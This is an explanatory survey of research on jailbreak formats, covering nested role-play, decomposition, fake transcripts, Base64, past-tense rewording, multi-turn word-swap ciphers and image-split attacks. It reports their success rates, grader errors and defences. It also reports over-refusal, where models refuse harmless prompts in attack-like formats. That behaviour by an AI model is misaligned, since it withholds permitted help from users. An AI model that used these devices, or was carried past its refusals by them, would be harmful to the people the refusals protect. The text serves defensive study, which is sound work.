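# Training language models to resist reusable jailbreak formats

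## What a reusable attack format is, and how models are trained to refuse

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something it would normally refuse. Companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, abuse and similar harms, and users have looked for ways around that training since the first such models came out. Many of these jailbreaks are reusable. For example, someone discovers that a model will explain a forbidden procedure if a character in a story explains it, posts the story online, and other people substitute their own procedures. Developers who want to prevent this have to decide whether to train against the individual harmful requests, the reusable prompts, or the model's tendency to answer differently when someone disguises a request.

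### Requests, wrappers and formats

The request is what the attacker wants from the model, stated plainly. The wrapper is the text the attacker adds around the request to change how the model responds. A request without a wrapper is a clean prompt. A format is a pattern of wrapping or arranging text that works with many requests. An attack family is a group of formats that rely on the same device, such as role-play.

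The simplest format is a fixed text with a gap for a harmful query. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) describes such a template as a function T that takes a harmful query q and returns the finished attack T(q). Other templates generate new wording around each query. The resulting prompts look more natural, but the rewriting sometimes weakens or loses the query's original intent.

Three formats recur in research on training models to resist jailbreaks. In nested role-play, the attacker places the request inside a story that a character tells within another story, sometimes several layers down. In decomposition, the attacker splits the request into pieces that each look harmless, and the model answers them separately or puts them back together. A fake transcript shows an assistant complying with earlier harmful requests and ends with the attacker's real request. Nested stories and fake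 transcripts can be templates with a gap for the request, while decomposition is closer to a procedure that the attacker has to apply afresh each time.

An attack's request and format vary independently. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) treated technique and intended harm as separate dimensions, since one technique can serve many harms and many techniques can lead to the same harm. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used the same separation to build a large test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

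The borders between families are much less settled. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism. It puts decomposition under cognitive overload and breaking words into separated tokens under encoding, while *JailBound* (2026) puts both under input fragmentation. *TERM* (2026) also has seven families, but two of them, a persona prompt and a nested-scenario attack, would belong to a single family in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Whether a defence works on an "unseen family" therefore depends on which classification is used.

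### How training produces refusals

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining on vast amounts of text leaves it able to continue almost anything, harmful instructions included. Refusal training comes afterwards. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the refusal becomes more probable after the request. For a request x and a refusal y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, they minimise the loss

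L(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which shrinks as the refusal's tokens gain probability. Developers also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model that saw only refusals in this stage would tend to refuse everything. Wrappers appear nowhere in the formula. If every x in the training data is a clean prompt, then what happens when someone wraps the same request is a matter of how the model generalises.

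Adversarial training puts wrapped prompts into the data deliberately. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe it as a loop with two steps. Developers first hold the model fixed and search for inputs that make it fail, by hand or with an automated attacker. They then train the model to respond properly to those inputs. The search starts again on the updated model, which may well fail on different prompts than before. In symbols, with θ for the weights, developers look for

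min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(x′, y) ],

where A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the search can reach. A great deal hangs on A(x). If the search only ever rewords stories, the loop hardens the model against stories, and any benefit against fake transcripts is a bonus.

Shah and colleagues doubt that the loop can make a model totally robust. They point to image recognition, where classifiers are still easy to fool for anyone with full access to the model, despite a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers. Text models are also harder to test because searching over discrete words is difficult, so failing to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

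Some methods intervene inside the model instead of in its prompt. As a model reads a prompt, it computes activations, which are lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from prompt to prompt. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current list h for a token, computes an adjustment f(h), and passes h + f(h) to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because later layers work from it, it is a natural place to look for, or tamper with, an internal trace of harmfulness or role-play. Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs the two-step loop with the attack applied to activations. Consistency training instead trains the model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it would to the clean one.

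### Scoring attacks and refusals

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grader. Researchers calculate it in different ways. Maple and colleagues divide harmful responses by all responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count a request as a success if any of up to K responses is harmful, so the ASR depends heavily on K. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 90, that is about 60%.

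Reading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so a program usually does the grading. The crudest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a more careful one. Their grader is a language model that receives the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

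score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

An answer that does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A vague, agreeable answer that gets 2 for each scores 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successful attacks, which excludes the vague answer. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, would include it because they count any score above zero.

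On 1,361 responses with human labels, Souly and colleagues found that their grader's scores were on average 0.012 too high on a 0-to-1 scale, while phrase matching gave scores that were 0.484 too high. Phrase matching overestimates success partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. In an extreme case reported by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translate the request into a rare language had an ASR of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by a grader that follows the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the tested models often just translated the request back into English.

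Later audits make StrongREJECT look less dependable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that a fine-tuned version of the grader had scored above 0.5. People judged 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though the paper prints its two percentages the wrong way round. Differences between the samples explain some of the disagreement with the earlier comparison, which included plain refusals that are easy to grade. The audit looked only at answers the grader had already flagged. Some came from an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, which gives it many chances to find an answer the grader misjudges.

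Graders also miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four graders with human majority votes on 596 answers. The published figures imply that people judged about 270 of the answers harmful, an ASR of 45%. A classifier built for grading caught 97% of those but wrongly flagged some harmless answers, which would put the ASR at 53%. A general chat model with a short grading prompt caught 17%, and its verdicts would give an ASR of 8%. Gao did not tune that prompt, so a better one might catch more.

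Error rates also do not carry over from one set of answers to another. The grader that Maple and colleagues used wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless answers in a human-labelled set. It flagged only 18.65% of all the answers to attacks in the benchmark itself, so the 37.9% rate cannot have applied there. The worst case for comparing formats is a grader whose errors depend on the format. Nguyen and colleagues ran a nested science-fiction attack on 150 combinations of request and model; one grader counted 56 successes and another counted none. A training method could seem to stop nested role-play attacks only because the grader does not recognise harm inside fiction.

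ASR should be reported alongside an over-refusal rate, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, especially ones that resemble attacks. Broomfield and colleagues wrote 1,200 harmless instructions that contain toxic words and another 1,200 that do not. The choice of harmless prompts affects the result. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that learns to select and rescale some of a model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens). It reports that one version let through 98.52% of benign prompts but had an over-refusal rate of 10.32%, presumably because the second figure comes from prompts that look more dangerous. For a model trained to resist certain formats, an obvious check is a harmless request in one of those formats, such as a novelist asking for a story within a story. In the benchmark of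 Maple and colleagues, three of eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to clean prompts. Those models may have been refusing the wrapper regardless of its contents, they may have failed to understand the prompts, or the grader may have misread the answers.

### The grid of requests and formats

Suppose a table has a row for each of 200 harmful requests and a column for each of ten formats, counting the clean prompt as the simplest format. Each cell is one prompt, so there are 2,000 in total. Refusal training on clean prompts covers one column, or 200 prompts. Training on the same requests in one nested role-play format covers another. The remaining eight columns, 1,600 prompts, get no training, and the question is how the model responds to them.

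An average over the table can hide a format that always works. Suppose the trained model refuses everywhere except in one column, where it always complies. Its ASR is only 10%, but an attacker who learns which format it is gets all 200 answers. If the same 200 failures were spread across the table, the attacker would have to find each one separately. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak methods on 313 requests. The best single method averaged a score of 0.74 on GPT-4o, and picking the best method separately for each request raised the average to 0.95. Some of that rise may be grader error, because the highest of 37 scores is the most likely to be too high by mistake.

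Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests from eleven kinds of harm, using eleven attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on clean prompts to 18.65% under attack. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Under attack, rates for the different kinds of harm ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%. The difference between attacks was larger, with role-play and template attacks reaching 35.7% and encoding tricks staying below 15%. The type of attack seems to have mattered more than the kind of harm, although the grader was so error-prone that this evidence is limited.

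### Four degrees of novelty

A test's distance from the training data determines what it can show. The easiest test puts an unseen request into a format used in training, which is a new row in a known column. An unseen variant is a known format with its wording or layout altered. An unseen family relies on a device that was absent from training. An adaptive attacker is not limited to the fixed table and changes the attack in response to the particular defence. If a developer trains on 150 of the 200 requests in two columns (300 cells), the 50 held-out requests in those columns give 100 cells for testing unseen requests. The other 1,600 cells test unseen variants or families, depending on how closely each column resembles the trained ones.

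These degrees are ordered, and a model can succeed at one for a reason that fails at the next. A model might learn to refuse any prompt that contains the opening sentence of the trained role-play. It would then refuse all 50 held-out requests in that format, but a reworded opening would defeat it. A model might instead learn to refuse harmful requests inside stories, however the attacker words them. It would then refuse reworded stories, but it might still comply with a request in a fake transcript, which contains no story. Even a model that refuses in all ten columns has been tested on only ten formats, and an adaptive attacker will search for others that work.

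Training a defence on clean harmful requests alone sometimes works almost as well as adding attacks to the training data. *AttentionSwitch* rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when its developers trained it only on clean harmful requests, and 96.58% when they also included hand-written templates and machine-optimised strings. These averages cover a particular collection of attacks, and an attacker who searches for prompts that beat this specific defence would be a harder test.

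An "unseen" attack is normally one that was absent from the experimenters' own training data, but the model they started from may have been trained on published jailbreaks during earlier safety training. Souly and colleagues suspected this when optimised strings that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret partly so that developers cannot tune models to them.

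A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in every format can take three approaches. The first is to train on more harmful requests, stated plainly, and rely on the model to recognise the harm whatever text surrounds it. The second is to add more known attack formats to the training data and hope that they prepare the model for new ones. The third is to train the model to respond the same way with or without a wrapper, by penalising it whenever a wrapper changes its response from the one it gives to the clean prompt. This training can include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

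## Theories of why refusals fail to carry over to new formats

A model that refuses a plainly stated request but answers it inside a story can still refuse, but something about the format prevents the refusal. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which point towards different kinds of training data.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways safety training fails. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a wrapper can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker might tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The model obeys because the instruction is harmless in itself and training has penalised refusals of harmless instructions. People who have just agreed to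 something rarely refuse it in the next sentence, so a refusal would then be an odd continuation, and the model goes on to answer.

To check whether the agreement itself mattered, Wei and colleagues ran this attack on 32 harmful requests, then ran it again with a plain greeting in place of the agreement. GPT-4 answered seven requests with the agreement and two with the greeting. They also tried a related wrapper that banned the usual refusal phrases. GPT-4 answered eight requests with that wrapper and none when they reversed its rules.

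Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn from the web to read Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits, without seeing a refusal of a Base64 prompt. It then understands the request but does not refuse it. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, mostly because it could not decode the text. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable, which is one reason Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem.

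If refusals fail because of mismatched generalization, developers can add the missing formats to the safety data. More examples may help less against competing objectives, because the conflict is part of what developers train for. For example, some common methods penalise a model for drifting from its pretrained version even during safety training. Many real attacks probably use both weaknesses, however. Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly because they had no access to the companies' training data. Without that data, mismatched generalization is also hard to refute, because anyone can describe a successful attack afterwards as lying outside what safety training covered.

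### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at the answer instead of the prompt. Their hypothesis is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

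Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor may stay as large as before, in which case the model continues with the harmful answer if anything gets it past the first token.

A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. Pretraining had evidently taught the model how to finish a refusal, so safety training only needed to teach it to start one. They then measured how much safety-trained models' token probabilities differed from those of their untrained versions over the text of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When they started the safety-trained Llama 2's answers with five tokens of a harmful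 answer, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1%.

Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on 256 requests whose answers often began with harmful text and then switched to a refusal. After this training, the five-token attack succeeded 2.8% of the time. The success rate of GCG, which appends a machine-optimised suffix to the request, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. A third attack varied the token-sampling settings. None of the three used a human-written format, so the experiment does not show whether deeper refusals stop jailbreaks that use stories or fake transcripts.

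*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, which determine how far a training example moves the weights, to explain why training concentrates on the opening of a refusal even though every token is in the loss. For a token with probability p and loss −log p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The first word of a refusal may have p = 0.01 in an untrained model and get a push of 0.99. If a later word already has p = 0.99, its push is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this on the assumption that the untrained model becomes almost certain of each next token once an answer is under way. Their measurements support only a weaker version, because probabilities rose sharply after the opening but they count values around 0.5 as high. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so certainty alone would not account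 for a very sharp concentration.

They also show that inserting a short harmful fragment partway through a long refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful. They address this by training models to recover from such fragments wherever they occur.

The hypothesis explains how a small change at the start of an answer can lead to a complete harmful response, but not why a story or a fake transcript changes the start. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization could explain that change, so the accounts complement each other.

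In models that write out reasoning before they answer, refusal can often be predicted as the reasoning begins. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four such models at the first token of their reasoning. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The first word alone predicted the outcome much less accurately. *First Token Matters* (2026) similarly reports that words such as "Okay" dominate in the final layers even when the model goes on to refuse. In Ri and colleagues' models, the signal that predicted refusal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before any visible reasoning. If this also holds for wrapped prompts, whether the model refuses depends largely on how it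 processes the wrapper.

Shallow refusals can be avoided. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a reasoning-based training method, after which the KL divergence on harmful requests stayed high throughout the response. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings.

### Structural safety

Broomfield and colleagues consider only prompts that differ in form but have the same meaning. They start with two sets of potentially harmful prompts and a one-to-one linking M between them. The linking is structural if the two prompts in every linked pair have the same meaning and are either both harmful or both harmless. A model is M-link safe if, whenever it responds safely to one prompt in a pair, it also responds safely to the other.

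For example, suppose a library assistant must not reveal the culprit in a mystery novel. One set contains English questions about who committed each murder, the other contains their Welsh translations, and M links each question to its translation. If the assistant withholds the culprit in English but reveals it in Welsh for even one novel, it is not M-link safe. If it reveals a culprit in both languages, that pair does not violate the definition, since neither response was safe. An assistant that refuses every question about books also meets the definition. M-link safety therefore measures consistency, and a developer still needs to check separately that the model refuses harmful clean prompts and answers harmless ones.

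In the strong version of the goal, safety carries over to every prompt with the same meaning. The weak version covers only attacks that preserve meaning, are understandable to people, work on several models, and work for many harmful goals without modification. The last condition makes a format reusable. Translation, ciphers and splitting a text over several turns qualify. Broomfield and colleagues contrast these with attacks based on competing objectives, which can greatly change the meaning of a prompt. Nested role-play is a borderline case, because a request for a scene in a novel may or may not be a request for the procedure in it.

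### The argument for training on formats

These theories suggest that refusals depend on form more than they should. Whether developers should therefore train on formats is a further question. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Attackers reuse formats across many requests.
2. There are far fewer formats than requests.
3. A model that learns to resist some formats becomes better at resisting others.
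4. Developers can achieve this without making the model refuse harmless uses of the formats.

If all four hold, an example of a format should protect against more attacks than another harmful request would, at an acceptable cost.

Researchers can test the first premise by developing a format on one set of requests and trying it on another, and so far the premise looks secure. Wei and colleagues tried their attacks on 317 requests they had not used to design them. Their strongest attack on GPT-4, which combined several devices, succeeded on 94% of the original 32 requests and 93% of the new ones. For Claude v1.3, the figures were 81% and 87%. Some formats do fit certain requests better than others. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that rewording a request as a question about the past worked well for general knowledge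 but sometimes failed for very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event.

The second is doubtful once attackers combine devices. With 20 devices used singly, in pairs or in threes, there are

20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

combinations. If order matters, there are 7,240, and each can have any number of wordings. Souly and colleagues used 313 requests in their tests, so on this count the formats outnumber a typical set of requests. Requests have endless variations too, of course. What matters is how many examples of each kind a model needs before it can handle the rest. If resisting 20 devices separately were enough to resist their combinations, the 1,350 would be no obstacle.

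Results for Claude v1.3 suggest that resisting each jailbreak technique separately is not enough to resist them in combination. Wei and colleagues combined a required opening for the response, a ban on refusal phrases and Base64. Separately, these succeeded on none, five and 12 of the 32 requests, so at most 17 requests succeeded with any single technique. The combination succeeded on 21, so at least four requests succeeded only when the techniques were combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same idea, that combinations can get past defences that stop each technique individually. A direct test would be to train a model on single techniques until it resists each one, then try them in pairs and threes.

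The second premise depends on the third, which needs tests on unseen families. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The model resisted every role-play attack they tried, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4, but at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 requests. R2D2, which was trained against GCG suffixes, was also vulnerable to a change of tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an attack success rate of 23% on requests in the present tense and 98% when they allowed 20 rewordings in the past tense. These cases don't show that training on formats never carries over, because both models had learned from a narrow range of attacks and a more varied set might teach something more general.

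The fourth premise requires harmless requests in the same formats. When Wei and colleagues put a harmless control request into the role-play wrappers, Claude v1.3 refused it, so the model may have learned to refuse the wrappers themselves. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. With 5% refusals, the attack success rate was zero and over-refusal was 22%. Those harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, so the results don't show how the model would treat an innocent question about the past. The third and fourth premises are also in tension, since the easiest way to resist unfamiliar formats is to refuse anything unusual.

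### Wrappers that change the right answer

Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with or without a wrapper, could avoid the counting problem because nobody would have to list the formats. That aim is clearly right for a translation or a cipher, but less clearly so when the wrapper changes what the user is asking for.

A model should refuse a request for a method of forging passports. If a novelist asks for a tense scene about a forger at work, the model should write it, but without instructions that a reader could follow. Refusing the novelist because the direct request deserved a refusal would be over-refusal.

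Historical questions raise a similar difficulty. A model can give a general answer to a question about how counterfeiters once made coins, but it should not answer a request for working instructions. Models appear to treat questions about the past as safer than questions about the future. With 20 attempts per request, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an ASR of 53% for past-tense versions and 5% for future-tense ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 88% and 61% on GPT-4o. Some of this leniency is a mistake, because a recipe works equally well in either tense. But some of the answers from OpenAI's o1 models that their graders counted as successes contained only generic information that a history teacher might reasonably want.

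In a professional setting, the right answer may contain more detail than the answer to the clean prompt. For example, a nurse has a good reason to ask at what dose a medicine becomes dangerous. But anyone can claim to be a nurse, and the model usually cannot check. How much weight the claim deserves depends on how much harm the answer could do if the claim is false.

The surrounding text can also make a harmless request harmful. Someone may ask which garden plants are poisonous to dogs after complaining that the neighbour's dog barks all night. A model that had learned to ignore surrounding text would supply the list. Research on image classifiers has documented the same kind of error. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change what almost any image showed without changing a network's internal activations.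 *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that defences against small changes to images of handwritten digits made classifiers miss changes to which digit an image showed. An attack that used this weakness could cut the classifiers' true accuracy to that of random guessing.

A narrower aim would be to keep the amount of usable harmful detail constant and let the rest of the answer vary. The novelist would get a scene and the would-be forger a refusal, but neither would get instructions for forgery. Structural safety is closer to this aim because it compares whether two responses are safe and ignores their wording. Consistency training compares the responses themselves, so it needs training pairs in which the wrapper is irrelevant. The narrower aim still does not resolve the nurse's case, where a legitimate user needs the dangerous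 detail.

### What the proofs cover

Formal results about adversarial training could support the third premise by showing when resistance carries over to attacks outside the training data. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, prove one about suffixes. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that moves information between tokens. In place of text, it reads N pairs of an input vector x and a number y, where y is a linear function of x, and predicts y for a final x. The attacker appends M further pairs and may shift each of their input vectors by a limited distance. If d is the number of dimensions of x, and training used M_train appended pairs while the test uses M_test, the expected error is at most of the order of

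d + d²/N + N² × M_test² / M_train⁴.

The last term stays the same if M_test quadruples and M_train doubles. Training on suffixes of length on the order of √M can therefore be enough to keep the bound from growing when attackers use suffixes of length M.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a particular starting point for the weights, unlimited training time and suffixes no longer than a fixed multiple of the original prompt. It also analyses training on a simpler upper bound on the real loss. It compares long and short versions of one attack, so the result concerns unseen variants of that attack. Nothing in the setup corresponds to a refusal, a story or the meaning of a request.

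Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extend the analysis to training that perturbs embeddings, the vectors into which a model first converts its tokens. With perturbations of size ε during training, their bound contains the factor

Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where the σᵢ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches different directions and σ_min is the smallest of them. Larger perturbations in training lower the bound on error under attacks on the input itself, provided that they do not also change the trained matrix too unfavourably. The setting is again linear regression, with the added condition that embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs.

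In the accompanying experiments on real models, training on meaningless strings apparently protected the models against a story format they had not seen in that training, which the theorem cannot explain. Fu and colleagues trained two models on 20-token GCG suffixes and then tested them with DeepInception, a nested role-play format. Its ASR fell from 76% to zero on Vicuna and from 89% to zero on Qwen2.5. The ASR of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna and from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5, and longer training suffixes brought no clear further gain. The zeros need some caution because graders can miss harm inside fiction, and the general helpfulness test did not check whether the models refused harmless nested stories. In Fu and Wang's tests, perturbing embeddings also cut DeepInception's ASR on Mistral from 49.8% to 1.0%, but the share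 of comparisons in which a grader preferred Mistral's ordinary answers to those of an older model fell from 91% to 16%. Mistral may have resisted the attack partly because it had become so much worse at answering.

*RAPO* (2026) proves a theorem consistent with the idea that combined formats are harder to resist. It represents a prompt as the average of k + 1 unrelated concepts, so each concept, including a harmful one, has weight 1/(k + 1). Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of reasoning steps devoted to safety must grow at least in proportion to k for the model to refuse. It is uncertain whether longer reasoning would help real models, because Ri and colleagues found that outcomes rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

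*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves, again under assumptions, that ways to jailbreak a model still exist after training on human preferences. The proof does not show how long an attacker would have to search for one, or whether the successful prompt would be a reusable format or work only once.

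## Experiments that keep the request and change only the format

If refusals depend on format, a model should sometimes refuse a request in one format and answer it in another. The direct test is to write the same request in two formats, send both to the same model and compare the answers. The topic and severity of the request cannot explain a difference, because they are the same in both prompts.

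Comparisons that change more than the format are harder to interpret, especially for multi-turn attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn method may beat another because it writes better prompts, decides better when to retry, or makes more attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, and that success rose with the number of turns. But a separate attack model wrote the single prompts, so the wording changed along with the number of turns.

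Matched pairs are limited because they only compare the behaviour of finished models. If a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request in a cipher, researchers cannot tell from the pair whether mismatched generalization or competing objectives caused the failure, whether training on ciphers would fix it, or whether the fix would extend to other formats. To find out, they have to change the training and test the pairs again.

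### One message or several

Broomfield and colleagues built pairs of single-turn and multi-turn attacks from 4,136 harmful instructions based on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. Each attack replaces the revealing words in an instruction with harmless ones and gives the model a key for swapping them back. The single-turn version puts the key and the encoded instruction in one message. The multi-turn version splits the same text across several messages. The model receives the key one line at a time, replies to each line, and then receives the encoded instruction. Only the division into messages and the model's own replies differ. Both versions use the word swap because attacks without it almost never worked in preliminary tests.

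The study tested eight models from the GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families and graded their answers with StrongREJECT. The average attack success rate was 21.0% in one turn and 24.1% over several turns.

A gap of three percentage points looks unimportant, but it does not show whether the same requests succeeded both times. Suppose an attacker tries 100 requests in two formats and each format has an ASR of 20%. If the same 20 requests succeed in both, the second format gains the attacker nothing. If 20 different requests succeed in each, an attacker who tries both formats gets 40 answers. To tell these cases apart, Broomfield and colleagues measured asymmetry. With b requests that succeed in both formats, s only in a single turn and m only over several, the two asymmetries are

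s / (b + s + m) and m / (b + s + m).

Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only in multi-turn form, 8.3% only in single-turn form, and the remaining 50% in both.

Some asymmetry would appear even if the format made no difference, because models choose their words partly at random. If every prompt had an independent 20% chance of success and was sent twice, 89% of the prompts that succeeded at all would succeed only once. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the figure expected from chance would be lower, but Broomfield and colleagues give no such baseline. Chance would not favour one format over the other, so the five-to-one imbalance for Opus is better evidence than the total asymmetry. The sample was probably small, though. The percentages exactly match five and one out of 12, and the standard errors on Opus's scores suggest roughly a hundred prompts or fewer per condition.

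Which format succeeded more often also depended on the details of the attack. When the prompt told GPT-4 to answer in Welsh, the ASR was 58% in one turn and 4% over several. When it asked for an answer in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, the ASR was 42% in one turn and 48% over several. Some attacks fail because the model loses track of the instruction. Across models, attacks that asked for a ciphered answer succeeded 20.2% of the time in one turn and 23.7% over several. Among attempts where the model had understood the instruction, the rates were 38.6% and 54.1%. The wider gap is suggestive, but excluding the other attempts removes different prompts from each format, so the two sets of prompts no longer match.

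### One image or several

Broomfield and colleagues wrote 500 harmful instructions for models that accept images and moved the harmful part into pictures of words. Some versions also used background colours as a cipher. The average ASR on six models was 16.4% when the words were in one image and 28.4% when they were spread over several. The same instructions in plain English text averaged about 4.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR rose from 0.6% with one image to 16.9% with several, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from about 50% to 42%.

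These rates count many weak answers as successes, since any StrongREJECT score above zero qualified. With the format that worked best on GPT-4o, half of the attacks succeeded by this standard, but the average score was only 0.20.

On a subset of the image attacks, the attack success rate was 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 44% for GPT-4o. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 69% of harmless instructions in the same formats, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent resistance may therefore have come from refusing the format regardless of the request.

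### Rewriting a prompt before answering it

If a model refuses a request in plain English but not in pictures, one remedy is to translate the pictures into plain English first. Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail, a safety check placed around a model, that does this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the incoming prompt and its images as a plain English instruction, without answering it.
2. GPT-4o answers the rewritten instruction.
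3. A grader checks whether that answer is a refusal.
4. If it is, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise GPT-4o answers the original prompt.

They tested the guardrail on the two image formats that had worked best against GPT-4o. It cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 44% to 6% and raised the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts refused, from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used toolkit from Nvidia, had a similar ASR of 7% but a false positive rate of 42%. When used with GPT-4, NeMo blocked every multi-turn cipher attack but also flagged 96.1% of completely harmless prompts in the same format.

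GPT-4o's weights stayed the same in the rewriting experiment, so it must already have been able to recognise most of these requests as harmful once they were in plain English. Adding more plainly stated harmful requests to its training data would probably have helped little. The model lacked a connection between the pictures and the refusals it had already learned.

The guardrail depends on the rewritten prompt still showing that the request is harmful. An attacker could look for a harmful prompt that GPT-4o summarises as harmless, and step 4 would then pass the original through. The tests didn't include this kind of attack. Rewriting could also cause over-refusal when the wrapper changes what the right response is. For example, a novelist's request for a scene about forgery might be rewritten as a request for forgery.

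### Questions about the past

Andriushchenko and Flammarion made a much smaller change. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm, first in the past tense and then in the future tense. One harmful answer in 20 attempts was enough for a success. With GPT-4 as the grader, the ASRs were:

| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
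|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing twenty attempts explains part of the rise over direct requests, but not most of it for GPT-4o, which already had an attack success rate (ASR) of 57% with a single past-tense attempt. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference between the past and future versions, because both had the same number. The measured ASR also depends on the grader. With a stricter grader based on Llama 3 70B, the past-tense ASR was 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

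The attack worked almost every time on most models for requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that make them recognizable as harmful in any tense.

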